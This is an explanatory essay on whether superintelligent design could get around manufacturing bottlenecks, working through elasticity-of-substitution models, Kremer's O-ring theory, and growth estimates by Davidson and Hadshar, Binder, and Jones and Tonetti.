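# Could superintelligent redesign and substitution get around manufacturing bottlenecks?

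## Weakest-link and average-input production

A bottleneck in manufacturing is an input whose shortage limits total output while other inputs stand idle. A car has thousands of parts, and a factory that has all of them except the brake controller cannot sell the car. It can park the incomplete cars and wait, or stop the line, but stocking more seats will not increase output. Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, also uses the example of a car, whose steel, rubber, spark plugs and radio must all arrive when and where the assembly line needs them, whether one company owns the whole supply chain or hundreds do.

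Bottlenecks matter for forecasts about artificial intelligence because of the industrial explosion, a proposed feedback loop in which automated factories build more and better automated factories. If the output of robots, chips and machine tools keeps doubling, some input will probably run short. Fast versions of the scenario assume that a superintelligent planner would design around the shortage. Such a planner would be an AI system, or many working together, far better than the best human engineers and managers at design and coordination. Whether the assumption holds depends on what happens to output when one input runs short, which economists have studied since the 1930s.

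### Fixed proportions and averages

The strictest description of the car factory assumes fixed proportions. Each car needs one brake controller and four wheels, so a factory with 100 controllers and 4,000 wheels makes 100 cars and has 3,600 wheels left over. Economists call this a Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief, the founder of input-output economics. It is the pure form of weakest-link production, in which the scarcest input determines output, however plentiful the others are.

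Much production is average-input rather than weakest-link. Output follows a weighted average of the inputs, so having plenty of one input partly makes up for a shortage of another. For example, a bakery short of butter can bake with margarine.

The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input can replace another. John Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced it independently in 1932 and 1933. HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution* defines σ as the percentage change in the proportions of two inputs when the rate at which one can stand in for the other changes by one percent. For firms that minimise costs, that rate equals the ratio of the two prices, so σ also measures how much a firm changes its mix of inputs when relative prices change. If a part doubles in price relative to everything else a car factory uses, then at σ = 0 the factory uses as much of it per car as before.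 At σ = 0.2 it uses about 13 percent less relative to other inputs, at σ = 0.5 about 29 percent less, and at σ = 1 half as much.

The usual formula built around σ is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced it in a 1961 paper whose history Biddle (2020) traces in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*. Take one scarce input E and a bundle X of everything else, and measure output Y and both inputs relative to their normal levels. Then

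Y = [α·E^r + (1 − α)·X^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

where α is the scarce input's normal share of costs. Statisticians know this expression as a power mean, as Jones points out. With r = 1 it is the ordinary arithmetic average. With r = −1, which corresponds to σ = 0.5, it is the harmonic mean. As r falls towards minus infinity, σ approaches 0 and the average turns into the minimum, which is the Leontief case. At σ = 1, r is zero and the formula becomes a weighted geometric average, Y = E^α·X^(1−α), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. So weakest-link production is itself a kind of average, one that puts all its weight on the worst-supplied input.

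At any σ from 0 to 1, output is zero when E is zero. When σ is below 1, output also stays finite even with an infinite supply of everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026) build their growth model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* on this property.

### A missing input, worked through

If an input makes up 1 percent of a product's cost, and its supply falls to a tenth of what the factory needs while the other inputs stay the same, then α = 0.01, E = 0.1 and X = 1. Under fixed proportions, output is the smaller of 0.1 and 1, so it falls to 10 percent of its original level, and nine tenths of all the other inputs sit idle.

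Now let σ be 0.2. The exponent r is (0.2 − 1)/0.2 = −4. Raising 0.1 to the power −4 gives 10,000, and multiplying by the 1 percent cost share gives 100. Adding 0.99 for the other inputs makes 100.99. The last step is to raise that to the power 1/r, or −1/4, which gives 0.315. The other cases go the same way:

| σ | r | Scarce input's term | Sum of both terms | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | (minimum rule) | smaller of 0.1 and 1 | 10% |
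| 0.2 | −4 | 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 | 100 + 0.99 = 100.99 | 100.99^(−1/4) = 0.315, about 32% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.99 = 1.09 | 1/1.09 = 0.917, about 92% |
| 1 | 0 | (geometric rule) | 0.1^0.01 × 1^0.99 | 0.977, about 98% |

Most of the recovery comes between σ = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, where output rises by 60 percentage points. Going from 0.5 to 1 adds only 6 more, so production doesn't need to be perfectly flexible, and a σ of about 0.5 would nearly be enough. But small improvements help little when production is very rigid, since output is still only 17 percent at σ = 0.1.

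In physical terms, σ in effect describes how thinly designers can spread a scarce part or material before the product stops working. If the factory at σ = 0.2 gets unlimited supplies of everything except the scarce input, output rises only from 31.5 percent to 31.6 percent, because each unit of the scarce input can support at most about 3.2 times as much output as it normally does. At σ = 0.5, the limit is 100 times.

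The severity of the shortage matters as much as σ. At σ = 0.2, losing a tenth of the input reduces output by 0.13 percent and losing half reduces it by 3.4 percent. The loss becomes ruinous only beyond that, so a 1 percent cost share is a fair guide to the effect of a mild shortage but not of a severe one. Under Hulten's theorem, a small change in one producer's productivity changes the whole economy's productivity in proportion to that producer's sales as a share of GDP. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) show in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* why this rule fails for large disturbances. Walmart and the electricity industry each have sales equal to roughly 4 percent of US GDP, yet a large cut in electricity would do far more harm than a similar cut at Walmart.

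The same point helps explain why a little substitution can matter a lot in one shortage and hardly at all in another. Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in the appendix to *What If?*, used the CES formula to estimate what Germany would lose without Russian energy. With energy at 4 percent of the economy and a 10 percent fall in supply, output drops by 10 percent at σ = 0 and by 0.4 percent at σ = 1. At σ = 0.04 it drops by only about 1.5 percent, so even slight substitution prevents most of the loss. In the nine-tenths shortage above, the same σ leaves output at 12 percent of what it would be without the shortage, barely better than fixed proportions. Bachmann and colleagues also caution that σ is very hard to estimate from data when the mix of inputs changes a lot, as it easily could in an industrial explosion. The formula also assumes that σ is constant, but a real product may allow easy substitution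 for the first 30 percent of an input and none after that.

### Quality as well as quantity

The missing inputs discussed so far were absent, but an input can also be present and fail. The space shuttle Challenger had all its parts, but it exploded in 1986 because cold weather made its O-rings, rubber seals between sections of the booster, malfunction. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993) builds a theory of production on that kind of failure.

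In Kremer's model, a product takes n tasks, and each task has a quality q, the expected share of the product's full value that remains after the task. A q of 0.95 can mean a 95 percent chance of perfect work and a 5 percent chance of ruining the product. Leaving machinery aside, expected output is n·B·(q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ), where B is output per worker when nobody makes a mistake. Because the qualities multiply, small lapses compound. A hundred tasks at 0.99 each preserve 37 percent of the product's value, while a hundred at 0.999 preserve 90 percent. In Kremer's example, halving quality in two tasks, machine maintenance and accounting, cuts output by 75 percent. Within one production chain, quantity cannot make up for low quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one.

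Jones reads Kremer's theory as the Leontief extreme. Slides for a more recent talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), add other examples of weak links, including Covid-era supply chains and the machines from the Dutch company ASML that chip factories depend on. But in Jones's 2010 paper, the effects of such dependence are often smaller than one might expect, because firms keep finding some ways to substitute.

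A factory with a shortage can substitute something plentiful but less proven. In the CES formula this solves the problem, but in Kremer's it introduces a new q below 1. If one replacement part has a q of 0.9, the product loses a tenth of its expected value. If ten parts are replaced at once, each with a q of 0.9 and each failing independently, 35 percent of the value is left. Where production runs in stages, a late mistake also wastes everything the earlier stages put in. This is why manufacturers insist on requalification, the tests and approvals that a changed part, material or process must pass before use in production. It is also a reason to be wary of the idea that a planner could re-engineer an entire product in a week, since each unproven change multiplies the product's expected value by another q below 1.

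### Three responses to a shortage

The most direct response is to make more of the input. Kremer gives the example of McDonald's in Russia, which arranged its own beef production because it could not buy beef of the quality it needed and was not free to import it. Making more of the input raises E in the formula without changing σ, but it takes land, machines and people away from other uses. Bachmann and colleagues note that moving resources into the critical sector can compensate for a low σ, though they expect little such movement in the short run. Kremer also warns that a firm that makes its own inputs has a longer production chain, and a breakdown anywhere along it stops the firm.

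Substitution means replacing one part or material with another while the product stays essentially the same. The most convenient substitute is a drop-in replacement, which requires no changes to the rest of the product. When an input is scarce, not every user has to find a substitute. Marginal Revolution's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023) explains, using fuel as the example, that the users with the lowest switching costs switch first, which leaves more for everyone else. Bachmann and colleagues' supplement to *What If?* (2022) criticises the "engineering view" for this reason. An engineer who looks at one process at a time can be right that nothing will replace gas in a particular furnace and still be wrong about the economy. This argument applies only when the input has several kinds of user, some of them flexible. When a single kind of factory takes nearly the whole supply of a specialised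 part, there are hardly any other users to free it up, and the engineer's answer is close to right.

It also matters whether the factory has lost one supplier or a whole class of parts. Baqaee and Farhi observe that firms within a sector can mostly replace one another's output easily, but the outputs of different sectors are poor substitutes for each other.

Redesign changes the product or process so that it needs less of the scarce input, or none. Kremer's model allows for this because firms choose how complicated a product to make. A video recorder can be a simple $150 player or an $800 machine with a timer, a remote control and automatic cutting of commercials. Making the simpler machine involves fewer tasks that can go wrong, but buyers get fewer features. The formula cannot always represent a redesign as movement along one curve. When σ is at or below 1, output falls to zero if any input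 does, but a redesign may change the recipe so that the input is no longer needed. A σ measured for a whole economy over several years already reflects such changes, and a theorem in growth economics gives conditions under which having many rigid designs to choose from makes production as a whole flexible.

### What better design would have to change

The effect of far better design on a bottleneck depends on whether it raises σ, how far, and how soon. Raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the output lost in the worked example's severe shortage from two thirds to 8 percent, while raising it from 0 to 0.1 leaves most of the factory idle. Bachmann and colleagues describe it as a classic result that elasticities are larger in the long run than in the short run, because production processes adapt. Suppose an industrial explosion would otherwise double output every year. If σ takes three years to rise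 enough to relieve the shortage, the shortage may already have prevented three doublings, so knowing that σ will eventually rise doesn't tell us much about how fast the explosion will be.

A superintelligent planner is assumed here to have both design skill and the ability to coordinate. It can produce and compare far more designs than human engineers can, and foresee more of the ways a change to one part disrupts another. It also knows which users can give up a scarce part with the least loss, and can send the remaining stock to the others without waiting for prices to move. Markets do this slowly, and companies that keep secrets from each other may not do it at all.

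A superintelligent planner still needs test results, machines and materials. It may predict very accurately how a new seal behaves in the cold, but somebody still has to run the test or find a good reason to skip it. Building new machines requires existing ones. Conversable Economist (2026), summarising Jones's recent work, makes a similar point that AI will not create more land or minerals. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, goes further and supposes that no amount of computing power can automate some essential physical tasks, in which case human labour keeps a share of income indefinitely. Because the model assumes that such tasks exist, it cannot show that they do. If the tasks instead require a very large but finite amount of computing power, they are eventually automated in the same model, after about 92 years in its numerical example.

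## The case that better design dissolves bottlenecks

### A million robots a month

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company whose AI systems become superintelligent at the end of 2027. In this scenario, the United States and China set up special economic zones during 2028, where AI acts as central planner and the usual bureaucratic rules don't apply. Human workers build factories there, with the AI giving them detailed instructions through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the factories are producing a million new robots a month.

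In the scenario Kokotajlo and colleagues describe, the first robots come out of converted factories, much as aircraft and tanks came out of car plants in the Second World War. They expect this conversion to go faster because superintelligences would design the robots and direct the work. The new robots are better than today's and cheaper to make, and they help build more efficient factories, which make better robots still. At first the zones buy materials and energy from the ordinary economy, but by the time they outgrow it, they have made their own mining equipment and solar panels. Kokotajlo and colleagues think such an economy could double in about a year on its own, and sooner if it trades with everyone else.

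One of their reference points is today's car factory, which produces about its own weight in cars in less than a year. But car factories assemble parts made in other factories, whose weight the comparison leaves out. Their claim is also conditional on the robot economy not running out of raw materials.

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander (2025), a co-author of the scenario, uses the wartime example of Willow Run, a bomber plant that the US government asked Ford to build. Three years after the request, it was making a bomber an hour. He credits near-unlimited money, government support, talented managers and Ford's existing capacity, and argues that a superintelligence would have all four. The scenario's argument is that if 1940s bureaucrats could do this in three years, a superintelligence could do it in one. Alexander is himself sceptical of this step. Money, permission and factories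 also don't supply a missing part, so better design would have to provide a way around the shortage.

Robot joints show how large a bottleneck better design would have to overcome. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, most robot components don't limit production, but high-precision reducers, a kind of gearbox, currently cap humanoid robots at roughly 500,000 a year. The scenario's million robots a month would be 24 times that if they were all humanoid. The planner could build reducer factories, accept coarser gearboxes, or design robots with fewer precise joints. Epoch AI expects the cap to rise as suppliers respond, but expects output to stay close to current trends until new factories open.

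*AI 2027* added a note in November 2025 that 2027 had been its single most likely year for human-level AI, and that its median estimates were somewhat later. A later date changes when the build-up would start, but not how fast it would go.

### Two estimates of the doubling time

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) is a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar that quantifies the industrial build-up. They call the note rough, and they assume plentiful AI that thinks as well as top human experts but no better.

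Davidson and Hadshar begin with human workers. AI could watch workers through cameras and microphones and advise each of them in real time. They estimate that this would make workers about twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. AI could also reorganise whole factories, which they estimate would raise output by another factor of about three, roughly the gap between top firms and average ones. Office workers moving to manual jobs, once AI does their thinking, would contribute a further factor of two. The combined gain is a factor of twelve, which they round to ten.

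Multiplying by the last factor assumes that twice as many workers make twice as many cars. That holds only if machines and materials double too, or if labour can freely replace them. Suppose labour is half of a factory's costs and everything else stays fixed. In the CES formula, doubling the workforce then raises output by 41 percent at σ = 1, by 33 percent at σ = 0.5, and not at all under fixed proportions.

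Davidson and Hadshar next make two estimates for robots, both assuming today's physical technology. The one they trust more starts from the capital stock. US manufacturing in 2022 added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note has billions, evidently a slip). If all of that value took the form of new capital, the stock would double in about two years. They expect AI management to cut this by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. They treat slow factory construction as a small correction, since very ambitious factories have been built in under a year. But in a footnote they call a sixfold speed-up "aggressive" because new factories are hard to build quickly.

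Their other estimate is based on how soon a robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and twice as well as the average person, would earn $240,000 a year and cost about $100,000, so it would pay for itself in five months. They then lengthen this estimate for two reasons. Today's robot price spreads the cost of the factory over perhaps ten years, and a factory that had to pay for itself within a one-year doubling would add ten times as much to the price of each robot. A five-month doubling would also require building new factories within weeks, when they now take one to two years. Both problems fade at a doubling time of about two years. Free AI thinking might halve the cost of a robot, which would bring the estimate back to about one year. They nevertheless conclude in the appendix that early doublings would probably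 take "on the order of a few years".

Both estimates assume free substitution because they count in dollars. A dollar of value added at a shampoo factory counts the same as a dollar at a machine-tool plant, even though the shampoo factory can't make a lathe. The payback estimate also keeps the robot's price at $100,000 however many robots people order, which assumes that gearboxes and chips never run short.

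Davidson and Hadshar argue that shortages of raw materials have never capped economic growth, because people used materials more efficiently, found substitutes or improved mining. They also point to the human body as proof that a capable worker can be made of carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and other abundant elements. In a LessWrong reply to *The Industrial Explosion*, one commenter questioned how much the growth record proves. The commenter reasoned that since the economy has grown by four or five powers of ten in 10,000 years, it would be surprising if resources stopped the next tenfold growth, but not very surprising if they stopped growth somewhere in the next thousandfold (only about ten doublings). That seems a fair reading of the record.

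### Growing every input in step

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) leaves out most of this freedom to substitute. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others. He replaces all human labour with robots and computers, but each sector still needs the same amounts of steel, electricity, machinery and other inputs per dollar of output as it does today. This is weakest-link production with σ = 0 between sectors.

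Binder then looks for the fastest growth such an economy could sustain if it reinvested everything. In matrix form,

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

where x lists the output of each sector, A·x is the materials and services that production uses up, D·x replaces worn-out equipment, and g·B·x is new equipment. B records how much equipment each sector needs per dollar of yearly output. The highest possible g is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann. For example, take an economy with a single product that needs $1 of equipment per $1 of yearly output. If materials and wear use up 40 cents of each dollar, 60 cents remain for new equipment. The economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.6 a year and doubles in 1.16 years.

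The real tables give similar numbers. Binder adds the costs and delays one at a time and compares different working hours:

| Years to double, with each row adding to the one above | Plants run as now | Wartime round-the-clock shifts | Every hour of the week, no downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Paying for robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
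| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. In the top row, running existing plants every hour of the week slightly more than doubles the growth rate, so most of the tenfold gain from AI-directed workers would have to come from machines that produce more per hour, or from more machines.

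Growth is fast here, even without substitution, because all the inputs grow together. In the earlier example, E fell to a tenth while X stayed at 1. Here E and X rise in step, and building another controller factory ends a shortage of brake controllers. The planner needs redesign only for inputs that can't be scaled up with the rest, so there is no need to find a substitute for each of the thousands of parts in a car.

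Most metals pass this test in Binder's calculation. Even if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed 20 times as much capital per tonne, growth under wartime shifts would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 a year, and he expects them to need just two or three times as much over the first several doublings. Oil fails the test because people have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Binder therefore models a switch to electricity, with growth of 0.50 a year on nuclear power or 0.45 on solar power with four hours of battery storage. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion* on LessWrong, he agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is not enough, though he noted that oil has plenty of substitutes. The same reader had calculated that extracting gold and silver from common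 rock at today's rate would cost more than the entire economy. Manufacturers would then have to redesign electronics to use much less gold.

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for this kind of growth. Machinery would have to grow from 1.1 to 17 percent of US output, and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. Binder estimates in a later part that this transition takes several years, with energy production doubling in about four. The one-year doubling describes an economy that has already made the transition. Substitution could help most during the transition, when some inputs are scarce relative to the rest.

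The model also can't show shortages within a sector. Because the tables add up products in dollars, Binder's calculation assumes no substitution between sectors and perfect substitution within each. This roughly matches how Baqaee and Farhi describe firms and sectors, but it fits poorly for a specialised part that only a few firms can make. Readers raised cutting-edge chips as the obvious candidate for such a shortage. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital the economy needs and that extra production can make up for long lead times, but he conceded that the bottleneck might be hidden within a larger sector. One reader suggested that the lithography machines for the most advanced chips might be hard to multiply, while older kinds of chip would be easy. If so, growth depends on whether older chips can substitute for advanced ones in robots.

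Long lead times are a problem even where the supply of an input can grow. A critic of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that a mine takes more than a decade to go from exploration to proof that it is worth digging, then 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction. A co-author replied that a three-year building time doesn't mean a three-year doubling time. Robots could double every year while each three-year round of construction multiplied the number of mines by eight. This works, but it requires starting eight times as many mines long before the economy can use them, and the capital invested in them earns nothing in the meantime.

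Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a simple model of how delays slow growth. If capital yields a fraction *a* of its value in new capital each year, and that new capital starts work only after a delay of *L* years, the steady growth rate *g* satisfies g = a·e^(−g·L). With a = 0.8 and no delay, the economy doubles in ten months. With a three-year delay on everything, it doubles in 2.2 years, so the delay slows growth a lot, but the doubling time can still be shorter than the delay. If better design made capital four times as productive, growth would be four times as fast without the delay, but with it the doubling time would fall only from 2.2 years to 1.2. Once delays are long compared with the doubling time, shortening them speeds growth more than improving the machines does.

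### Old recipes and cheap machines

Binder next allows redesign, but only using methods that exist now or existed in the past. A robot-run factory doesn't need offices, driver's cabs or a payroll department. If the economy doubles every year, cheaper machines that wear out sooner would also be better than machines built to last 30 years, which would be a negligible part of the capital stock for nearly all of their lives.

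Binder also lets the economy go back to older recipes. A steel mill from 1947 used more workers and fewer machines per tonne than a mill from 2017, which becomes an advantage when cheap robots can do the workers' jobs. Of the 398 sectors, 97 make goods similar enough to compare with those in at least some of the earlier tables. For each of these goods, a computer program picks the cheapest recipe from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. With these changes combined, Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months, about half as long as with today's recipes.

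This is better evidence for redesign than a promise of future inventions, because factories have already run on each recipe. It is weakest where Binder compares goods by inflation-adjusted value instead of physical units, because a 1947 part of equal value may not fit a 2017 machine. Binder is also more cautious about management than Davidson and Hadshar, who assumed a threefold gain. In his data, plants at the 90th percentile produce roughly 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs, and he thinks better management and related improvements could close only about a third of the measured spread between plants.

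Even the fastest cases include some physical delays. Binder assumes no regulatory delay and the fastest construction anyone has demonstrated, but concrete still has to set, furnace linings have to cure, and a new chip factory needs time to raise the share of chips that work. He leaves out the queues for turbines and transformers, which can last several years, because they reflect too little capacity rather than the time it takes to make the equipment. Leaving them out is reasonable for long-run growth, but a planner in the first year would still face those queues.

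None of these calculations estimates how probable such growth is. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, and the person who cross-posted the podcast to the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

### Shorter supply chains

All of this growth still depends on long supply chains. Some optimists go further and expect new manufacturing methods to eliminate most of each chain, leaving few specialised parts that could run short.

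A mild form of redesign is to make everything smaller. An engineer replying to Binder's third part argued that most industrial processes run five times faster at a fifth of the size, with exceptions such as ovens and electric motors. He calculated that a miniature machine shop could copy itself in about five weeks, and that tiny shops could later build full-sized ones. A miniature shop would still need all the same parts, only smaller.

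Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to end in nanotechnology, with very small machines that build a wide range of structures. They cite biology as evidence that it could be fast. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, and neither depends on outside suppliers for parts such as gearboxes. In the replies, one commenter proposed using biology directly. A thousand engineered fruit flies of one milligram each, doubling every two days, would reach the mass of 10 billion 100-kilogram robots in 100 days. The flies would then merge and transform into large working bodies, as a caterpillar turns into a butterfly. The commenter favoured this approach because the doubling time is short and it doesn't depend on complicated worldwide supply chains.

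Fifty doublings do multiply a mass by about 10^15, but no such fly exists. Another commenter objected that designing organisms for arbitrary tasks would take a superintelligent understanding of biology, and that building accurate simulators would first require much of the same understanding. The proposer thought near-human AI might manage with enough computing time, and cited existing life as proof that most of the idea is possible. One of the essay's authors doubted the merging step, because metamorphosis changes one organism rather than joining millions, and asked how the flies would take instructions.

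Development time depends partly on how many trials a better designer needs. In the same thread, one participant said that modern engineers can build a working rope bridge at the first attempt, where ancient builders might have failed a thousand times first. The essay's author accepted that superintelligence might gain a similar advantage from new ways of organising research. But bridge engineers have good theory and precise measurements, and the dispute over the flies is about whether biologists can have anything comparable.

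Davidson and Hadshar also give a reason why nanotechnology would come late. They expect some kinds of technical progress to speed up only after the industrial explosion has begun, because experiments need physical infrastructure. On that view, ordinary factories with long supply chains would have to equip the laboratories that develop nanotechnology, and the early shortages would come before nanotechnology could relieve them. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* asks how much sooner an army of AIs could develop nanotechnology, and calls for engineers to work through such questions. The only public example of such work it identifies is Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that abundant robot labour could build.

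## The case that bottlenecks stay binding

Binder's one-year doubling applies to an economy in which robots and computers have already replaced every worker. Jones and Tonetti, two growth economists at Stanford, study how an economy gets to that point and expect the transition to take decades.

Their scepticism starts from the historical record, in which US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Perhaps the economy needed all of these inventions just to keep growing at that pace. Jones's favourite comparison is that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, while its owner is nowhere near that much more productive (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). He attributes this to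 computers making some tasks almost free while people went on doing the others at about the old speed.

### Tasks done by people and by machines

In Jones and Tonetti's model, production consists of a fixed list of tasks, which the CES formula combines with σ below 1. Within a single task, capital and labour replace each other freely:

Yᵢ = ψₖᵢ·Kᵢ + ψₗᵢ·Lᵢ

Here Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the capital and labour that firms assign to task i, and ψₖᵢ and ψₗᵢ are how much of the task one unit of each gets done. Firms hand a task to machines once a machine's productivity relative to a worker's, ψₖᵢ/ψₗᵢ, exceeds the cost of capital relative to wages. Machines can therefore easily replace workers within a task, but it is hard to substitute one task for another.

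As a warm-up, they let one group of tasks become infinitely productive and leave the rest unchanged. Because σ is below 1, the group's term in the CES sum shrinks to zero, and output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the group's share of costs. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by 0.9 percent at σ = 0.3 and by 2 percent at σ = 0.5. They then take a third of GDP to stand for all cognitive work. Making that infinitely productive raises output by 19 percent at σ = 0.3 and by 50 percent at σ = 0.5, and more than triples it at σ = 0.75.

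The figure of less than a fifth of GDP may not capture the full value of a superintelligent planner, even though design is cognitive work. The calculation holds everything outside the group fixed, including the machines and processes that better designers would improve. Only a separate simulation, in which inventions feed back into production, includes those effects.

### The evidence for σ = 0.3

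Jones and Tonetti can't observe σ between tasks directly, so they use studies of how easily industries replace labour with capital. These include a meta-analysis with a mean estimate of 0.3 and more recent work with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and of 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits because firms also hand more tasks to machines when wages rise, which makes the measured elasticity higher than σ between tasks. This is a good argument for a σ well below 1, but not for 0.3 in particular. The recent estimates would also allow 0.4 or 0.5, and the warm-up results change considerably with the value chosen.

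They also look at the share of income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent of value added in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although computing power has grown enormously. With σ below 1, the price of an input that becomes plentiful falls faster than its quantity rises, so its share should fall. Again, this supports σ being below 1 more strongly than it supports any particular value. At σ = 0.3, if computers had kept to the same tasks, each doubling of their output relative to the rest of the economy would have cut their share by four fifths. The actual fall since 2000 is about 30 percent. The model can explain the smaller fall, because computers kept taking over new tasks, but this means that we can't infer σ from the share alone.

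The rate at which machines take over tasks is the least certain number in the model. To estimate it, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade, a measurement they call "heroic". The resulting estimates are that machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Combined with official productivity data, this implies that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

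On the main estimate, at least 87 percent of productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if machines had kept improving only at the tasks they already did then. Even at σ = 0.1, 57 percent of the growth would have been lost. Most of the benefit came from using machines for more tasks, which strengthened more of the weak links.

### Faster growth, slowly

The simulation adds a feedback loop. Ideas make machines much more productive and people slightly more productive, machines take over further tasks, output rises, and a fixed share of output funds research into new ideas. Ideas also get harder to find. With the parameters Jones and Tonetti take from earlier research, research spending must rise eightfold each time the stock of ideas doubles to keep ideas growing at the same rate.

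They run the loop with two assumptions about how fast machines improve. If machines improve at the pace seen across private business since 1950, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. Infinite income is impossible, so the equations must leave something out, but the date shows roughly when growth would explode in the model.

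The first 75 years of the slower simulation look almost the same whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3 percent of them for good. The paths separate only when machines either take over the last tasks or don't. If they do, output becomes proportional to capital, as in Binder's robot economy. So the two sides largely agree about how an economy that needs no workers would work, but disagree about how soon it could exist.

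The slow result is also closer to the fast one than the growth rates suggest. A number Φ measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate, and if it is above 1, growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation:

Φ ≈ (g_L + x/(1 − σ)) / g_Y

where g_L is the yearly improvement of people at their tasks, x the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g_Y the growth of total output. With their historical values, this is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or 0.98. Their full calculation gives 0.95, which implies a long-run growth rate of 19 percent a year, though the economy takes a very long time to get there. Putting σ = 0.5 into the same approximation gives 1.3, which is explosive. The prediction for the next few decades is sturdier than the one for the distant future, since even a Φ of about 2, in the computer case, takes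 around 40 years to produce an explosion.

The projected dates also keep changing. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarised a February talk in which the delay before explosive growth was 75 years. The figures above come from a late March draft, which carries a warning that its numbers may change. Jones's slides from May include a case called "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which growth reaches 13 percent while the simulation is still well short of explosive growth.

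### From tasks to parts

The weak links in all of these results are tasks that people do. Growth is slow because people improve at a given task by only 0.5 percent a year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection. All capital in the model is interchangeable, so it has no equivalent of the chip-making machines in Jones's talks. Firms can move capital from any task to any other, and a dollar of output can become a dollar of any kind of equipment, so a car factory in the model could never lack a part such as a brake controller.

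The value of 0.3 therefore can't be carried over to parts and materials, because studies of how firms replace workers with machines don't show whether one alloy can replace another. The model's algebra still applies. If σ stays below 1 and the supply of some essential input grows by 3 percent a year, output can't grow faster than that for long, whether the input is nursing care or a rare metal. But manufacturers can make more of most parts by building more factories, as Binder's calculation assumes. In manufacturing, the sceptical case therefore depends on inputs that remain slow to produce even when robots do the work, such as test results, ore from new mines, or machines that take years to build.

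The model also limits inventions to new ways of doing old tasks, because every task on its list has to be something people have always done. Jones and Tonetti's example is tilling the soil, which farmers did by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Farmers use whichever method costs least, so inventing a better one is equivalent to raising productivity at that task and doesn't remove it from the list.

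Redesign sometimes removes a task. Some farmers, for example, now sow straight into the remains of the last crop without tilling. The CES formula can represent this, because removing a task has the same effect on output as becoming infinitely good at it. But under the model's rule for inventions, a single stock of ideas raises machine productivity at every task in fixed proportions, so researchers can't single out tilling and eliminate it.

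Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed because, when tasks are complements, adding one can easily reduce output by creating another weak link. They also tried a version in which inventors create new goods that need new tasks. They found it much more complicated, with many of the same predictions, and left it for future work.

### Aiming research at the bottleneck

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to this rule for inventions. He argues that in practice companies would have intense economic incentives to direct research at whichever tasks were holding production back. He was responding to an earlier draft, but the later one has the same rule.

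The CES formula shows how strong the incentive to relieve a bottleneck could get. At σ = 0.3, doubling the supply of an input that makes up 2 percent of costs raises output by 0.7 percent. If scarcity has driven that input up to half of all costs, doubling it raises output by 25 percent. Jones makes the same point in his slides: weak links are the source of scarcity, so they earn high returns. A competent planner would therefore aim its research at them.

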